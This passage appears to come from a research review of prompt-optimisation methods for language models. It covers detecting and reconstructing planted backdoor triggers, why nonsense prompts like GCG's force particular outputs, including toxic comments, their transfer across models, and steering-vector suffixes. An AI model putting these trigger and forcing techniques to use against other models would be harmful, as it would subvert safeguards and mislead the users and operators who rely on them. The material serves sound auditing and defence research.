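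*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares how often a method called CSO and a baseline called ML recover triggers that make a model write longer answers, using four models with up to 12 billion parameters. Both methods recovered a one-token trigger in every run. On a three-token trigger, CSO succeeded in 212 of 240 runs and ML in 87. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), which tests the method on classifiers, older methods, including universal triggers, also fell furthest behind CSO on a three-token trigger. These triggers are much shorter than the sentences and word lists in the competition, so the results don't show that CSO would have succeeded there.

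Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, call a search over the whole vocabulary infeasible and get their candidates from the model instead. They give it only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. Models with planted triggers often write out memorised training examples, including the trigger. The researchers collect strings that recur in these outputs and test pieces of them as triggers, looking for pieces that make the output more predictable and unlike the model's usual answers, and that receive little attention from the rest of the prompt. The method uses no gradients and doesn't require knowing the target.

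The method detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Its reconstructed triggers matched the real one perfectly on one family of 12 models, but on a family of 12 Llama models the average similarity was 0.65 out of 1. All the models had essentially the same trigger, so the test hardly varied what the method had to find.

The method depends on the model reproducing its training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model trained to react to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the hidden behaviour, and that sample would not have triggered it. The samples were drawn without the varied settings that Bullwinkel and colleagues used, so the test did not exactly repeat their procedure.

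### When several triggers work

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because parts of it often work too. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the planted behaviour about half the time. In another experiment, their scanner found a string that at least doubled the rate of insecure code but looked nothing like the real trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted ones could activate the hidden behaviour. Any of these strings is enough to detect tampering, but they are much less useful for working out what an attacker planned to type.

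Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, try to separate planted triggers from other strings by altering each candidate. They expect a planted trigger to keep working after small changes, such as different capitalisation, and an accidental one to stop working. They also append a harmless instruction, but they contradict themselves about the result they expect. In one passage the real triggers should keep working, and in another they should fail. The finding that partial triggers often work supports the test with small changes, at least for some models.

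Some triggers are meanings, such as the information that the year is 2028, which a prompt can express in many ways. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* studies models with such triggers, using methods that work on the model's internal vectors. These methods identified the trigger in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones. A token search might find one sentence that activates the backdoor, but the auditor would still have to work out which part of the sentence's meaning matters.

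## What the optimised prompts look like and why they work

These searches usually produce prompts that look like nonsense. For instance, "crossesFootnote Several panels accidentally have feather 517 chant collectively" makes Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, write ", as if they were a single bird." Such a string might work through an accident of the model's weights or through the meaning its words have for the model, and there is evidence for both. Some tokens have a recognisable link to the output, but the exact text often depends on tokens with no such link.

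The example comes from *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024). The researchers let Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia, then used GCG to look for ten-token prompts that produce the same continuations. They left out continuations close to the real article, so memorised text shouldn't explain the results. They ended up with 208 prompts that exactly produced their targets, which averaged 8.4 tokens.

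### Which tokens matter

Rakotonirina and colleagues first deleted tokens one at a time, as long as the output stayed exactly the same. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts and removed about a fifth of all tokens. The search has to fill ten positions even when fewer would be enough. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-words made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that remained.

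They then tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in Pythia's training data. Half of the tokens had at most 15 substitutes that left the output unchanged, but the average was 303 because some had a great many. The paper calls tokens with many substitutes fillers. Their positions need a token, but many unrelated ones will do. When a token had few substitutes, they tended to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

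Some replacements changed the output in a way that makes sense. Changing "feather" to "bands" in the example above gives "a single band". In another prompt, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" turned "the largest city in Arizona" into "the largest city in Canada". This tendency was weak among the replacements that changed exactly one word of the output, about 3% of the total. The new prompt token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one in 59% of these cases, compared with 48% for the original prompt token.

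The prompt's last token was by far the hardest to delete or replace. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in the training data, but the prompt's last token and the output's first token typically formed a pair about as common as one in ordinary text. For example, "Collectively, as if" is normal English, whatever comes before it.

Natural prompts gave similar results on the same tests. In the original Wikipedia passages, which averaged 39 tokens, 61% of the tokens could be removed without changing the continuation, and the last token again mattered most. Fillers and keywords therefore seem to reflect how these models process text in general, so optimised prompts are less likely to work by an entirely separate mechanism.

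### Prompts that imitate a natural prompt

A search can also try to match everything that a natural prompt makes a model write, instead of one text. Melamed and colleagues did this with their GCG searches on Vicuna-7B, described earlier. They call the results "evil twins" of the natural prompts. If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are texts that the model wrote in response to the original prompt $p^*$, the distance to another prompt $p$ is

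$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ \log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p) \big].$$

This estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if both prompts give every text the same probability.

For the instruction "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", at a distance of 16.3 from the original. GCG found a garbled string ending in "cation of stars efect", at a distance of 4.4. These distances compare the log probabilities of whole texts, so a typical response to the original instruction is about 80 times less probable under the garbled prompt and about 12 million times less probable under GPT-4's question.

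In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) measured each token's influence by removing tokens one at a time and using the same distance to record how far the outputs moved. Across 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, one token usually mattered far more than the rest. In base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, that token was most often a punctuation mark, and otherwise most often a noun. Natural prompts showed a similar pattern.

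To make the prompts easier to interpret, they also trained a small model on children's stories, with whole words as tokens. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the search returned a list of mostly unrelated words that included "Tom" and ended with a full stop. Removing the full stop moved the outputs by 16.2, while removing the next most influential word moved them by only 2.8. In the natural sentence, removing the full stop moved them by 14.8 and removing "Tom" by 7.7. The full stop was the most influential token in both, but the name had much less influence in the optimised prompt.

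Optimised prompts also contained more tokens that are rare in the training data than natural prompts did. Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest that a model has learned less about rare tokens, so these tokens may have a stronger effect during the search. A simpler explanation is that GCG chooses from the whole vocabulary, and most tokens in it are rare. Comparing the optimised prompts with random strings would help to separate the two explanations, but the published comparison is only with natural prompts.

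### How fragile the prompts are

The studies seem to disagree about how many of a prompt's tokens are unnecessary. *Talking Nonsense* found that removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of successful 20-token prompts. For Llama 2, deleting all the punctuation broke 97%. Melamed and colleagues expected some tokens in their prompts to be irrelevant, so they replaced tokens with a marker for unknown text. Nearly every replacement changed the output distribution, usually by more than replacements in natural prompts did.

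These results are more consistent with the deletion experiment than they appear. If only about a fifth of tokens are unnecessary, removing one at random should break most prompts. Even when 15 of 10,000 substitutes for a token work, almost all replacements fail, and the marker can be one of them. The measures also differ, since any small change in probabilities affects the KL divergence but may leave the greedy output unchanged.

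The evidence on word order is mixed. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled their prompts and compared the new outputs with the old ones using BLEU, which measures shared word sequences. Optimised prompts scored 0.03 and natural prompts 0.02, so shuffling almost completely changed the outputs of both. Keeping the last token in place raised the score for optimised prompts only to 0.06, which means that the order of the earlier tokens matters too. But Melamed and colleagues found that shuffling changed the outputs of natural prompts more than those of optimised prompts on every Pythia model they tested. They found no clear difference on Vicuna, and on Mistral the optimised prompts were more sensitive to shuffling.

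The results may differ partly because the first study required one exact sentence, which any shuffling is likely to spoil, while the second measured shifts in the whole distribution. Shuffling may also do less damage to an optimised prompt that only loosely imitates its original. But neither point explains why the result varies between models.

### What happens inside the model

Models represent optimised and natural prompts differently, even when the outputs are similar. In 2025, Melamed, McCabe and Huang trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vector at the prompt's last token. The classifiers could tell optimised prompts from natural ones with high accuracy using only a few of the vector's coordinates. *Talking Nonsense* likewise found that optimised, natural and random prompts formed separate clusters in Llama 2's last layer. However, the 2025 classifiers could barely tell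 random prompts from natural ones.

The differences mostly disappear just before the output. In chat models, the next-token predictions for an optimised prompt and its natural counterpart started out similar, diverged in the middle layers, and converged sharply in the last few. The researchers also zeroed the coordinates that best separated the two kinds of prompt. In most layers, this disturbed the model's predictions about equally for both, so optimised prompts don't seem to depend on those coordinates more than natural prompts do.

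### Which texts are easier to force

*Talking Nonsense* links the success rate to the target's predictability as well as its length. Across its four collections of texts, the success rate was higher for those that were more predictable for the models. This trend rests on only four points, and individual texts showed no clear trend. Stronger evidence comes from a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. GCG made this version produce 36% of 60 sentences about the books, compared with 66% for the original model, and the sentences were less predictable for the retrained version.

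The 36% doesn't show that the retrained model still stored these facts, because a 20-token prompt can supply part of a sentence itself. On average, the prompts in this study shared about two tokens with their targets. But prompts that shared more tokens weren't noticeably more likely to succeed, so copying is at most part of how the prompts work.

Nonsensical prompts can work better than a clear instruction. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, optimised prompts gave sentences from Wikipedia an average loss of 0.60 per token, while asking the model to repeat the sentence gave 1.9. On Vicuna-7B, the plain request did better, with a loss of 0.09 against 0.26 for the optimised prompts. Llama may do badly on the plain request because it tends to begin with a remark of its own, which makes the sentence's first token unlikely.

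### Making the prompts readable

The usual remedy for unreadable prompts is to add a fluency term to the objective. For a prompt of $m$ tokens, Jones and colleagues use the average log probability of each token given the ones before it:

$$\phi_{\text{fluency}}(x) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{i=2}^{m} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The search multiplies a measure of how good the prompt's English is by a weight and adds the result to the quantity being maximised. A higher weight favours better English but makes the target less likely.

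Melamed and colleagues measured how the fluency term affects the imitation. (Their formula adds the prompt's log probability to a loss that the search minimises, which would reward unlikely prompts, so the sign is probably a misprint.) The search found the closer imitation without the term for 70% of the 100 instructions. Prompts found with the term contained fewer strange characters but were still far from fluent. One reads "fersдро outline between active listening and regular listening". Removing about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, all absent from a sample of English text, got rid of the strange characters without making the imitations clearly worse.

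Another option is to hold the prompt's opening fixed. Jones and colleagues tried phrases such as "She said" and let ARCA choose only the tokens that followed. This guarantees a readable start but leaves the search fewer positions to change. In their test with senators' names, allowing only lowercase tokens also lowered ARCA's success rate by 17 points on GPT-2.

Short optimised prompts can be readable. Among the prompts ARCA found for GPT-2, "Cruz rival" produces "Marco Rubio", "Sen libertarian" produces "Rand Paul", and "football Cincinnati coach" produces the name of Tommy Tuberville, who used to coach there. Others contain mistakes, such as "Oklahoma Senator" for John Cornyn, who represents Texas, or make no obvious sense, such as "avg volcano Senator" for Joe Manchin.

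How natural the prompts look can also depend on the model being audited. Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that make GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J produce toxic comments. The search objective did not reward fluency, but the prompts found for GPT-J were more natural than those for GPT-2, as measured by the probabilities GPT-3 assigned them.

### Whether the prompts work on other models

Some optimised prompts also work on a model they weren't optimised for, which suggests that they don't depend entirely on accidents of one model's weights. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completes with two-token toxic comments and gave them to GPT-3. Half produced the same first token as on GPT-2, and a fifth produced something toxic.

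Common English phrases can explain much of why these prompts work. ARCA's list of solutions for GPT-2 includes "winners and", which the model completes with "losers", and "imposed the", which it completes with "death penalty". Almost any model trained on English would give similar completions.

Melamed and colleagues found broader transfer. They gave 100 of their Vicuna prompts to 14 models and had GPT-4 rate how well each response answered the original instruction. On Vicuna-7B itself, 71 prompts earned the top rating, compared with 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku.

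However, these searches started from readable prompts suggested by GPT-4, and some of the wording survived. The prompt for "Name two ways to aerate soil" became "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which a capable model could treat as a badly misspelled question. The high ratings on other models are therefore weak evidence that the nonsense itself transfers.

For the Pythia models, the searches started from arbitrary tokens. The table gives the average KL divergence from the original prompts, so lower is better:

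| Prompts found on | Tested on Pythia-70M | Tested on Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 13.3 | 28.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 18.0 | 19.7 |

The paper concludes that prompts transfer much better from large models to small ones than the other way round. It compares each prompt's divergence on the new model with its divergence on the model where the search found it. That comparison favours transfer to small models, because divergences on them are generally lower. When transferred prompts are instead compared with prompts found on the target model itself, they are 35% worse on the small model and 44% worse on the large one. Larger models may still produce slightly more portable prompts, but the advantage is much smaller than the paper's comparison suggests.

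### Matching a change in the model's activations

A bachelor's thesis dated August 2026, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, replaces the target text with a target state inside the model. A steering vector is a direction in the space of a model's activations (its internal vectors) that corresponds to some behaviour. Adding it while the model runs makes that behaviour more likely. The thesis's vector for answering in German is the average activation on German questions and answers minus the average on English ones.

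The search then looks for a 20-token suffix to an English question that has the same effect. It first runs the model on the question alone, adds the steering vector, and records the resulting activations $t_{\ell,p}$ at four layers $\ell$ and at the positions $p$ of the formatting tokens just before the response. If $a_{\ell,p}$ are the activations when the suffix is present, GCG minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \sum_{p} \lVert a_{\ell,p} - t_{\ell,p} \rVert^2.$$

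On 30 questions, these suffixes made Gemma 2 2B answer in German 86.7% of the time, almost as often as adding the vector itself (90%). Ordinary GCG, which targeted the German for "Here is my answer in German:" as the opening, worked 36.7% of the time. On Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 96.7% for these suffixes and 83.3% for ordinary GCG, a difference of only four questions.

The thesis also measured how each suffix changed Gemma's activations and averaged the changes over the 30 questions. Adding twice this average to the activations, without any suffix, produced German answers in 80% of cases. The suffixes therefore seem to work largely by moving the activations in a direction that represents "answer in German", even though their text doesn't have to ask for German. The search was designed to find suffixes that do this, so the result doesn't show that prompts optimised for a fixed text work the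 same way. The suffixes also reproduced the other behaviour in the thesis much less reliably, so German may be an easy case.

A single suffix optimised on 20 questions worked for 73.3% of new ones, but on the larger Gemma 2 9B it worked for only 5% of the original 20. In another run, GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as readable text halfway through the search. The final suffix worked for 96.7% of new questions on the small model and all of them on the large one. The rewrite probably put the request for German into words that either model could follow.

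### What an auditor can infer

A readable prompt can reveal an association that the model has learned, but the auditor still has to work out which words matter. GPT-2 completes "Kansas Treasurer" with "John Kennedy", who was treasurer of Louisiana. The model may wrongly connect Kennedy with Kansas, or it may connect him with the word "Treasurer", with "Kansas" having little effect. Trying other states would help to distinguish these explanations. If "Ohio Treasurer" also produces Kennedy's name, the original completion is little evidence that the model connects him with Kansas.

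A search can choose from 2.5 billion two-token prompts, so it may find a readable one that produces a name largely by coincidence. An association is more convincing if the name is also produced by prompts the auditor writes by hand, such as a full question about who holds the office.

An unreadable prompt by itself shows only that the model can be made to produce the output, but its fragments can suggest what to test next. In *Talking Nonsense*, prompts for sentences from Wikipedia often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although the sentences never did. These fragments may reflect only the style of the sentences, so they don't show that the model had seen the sentences on Wikipedia. A sentence that begins "Porrorchis is a genus of worms" sounds like an encyclopedia entry even to someone who has never read it.

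People can pick out the influential tokens to some extent. The four researchers behind the 208 Pythia prompts marked the tokens that looked important to them, and these had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. Since they could see the output while marking, this doesn't show that anyone could predict it from the prompt. An auditor can check such guesses by replacing the marked tokens and seeing whether the output changes to match.
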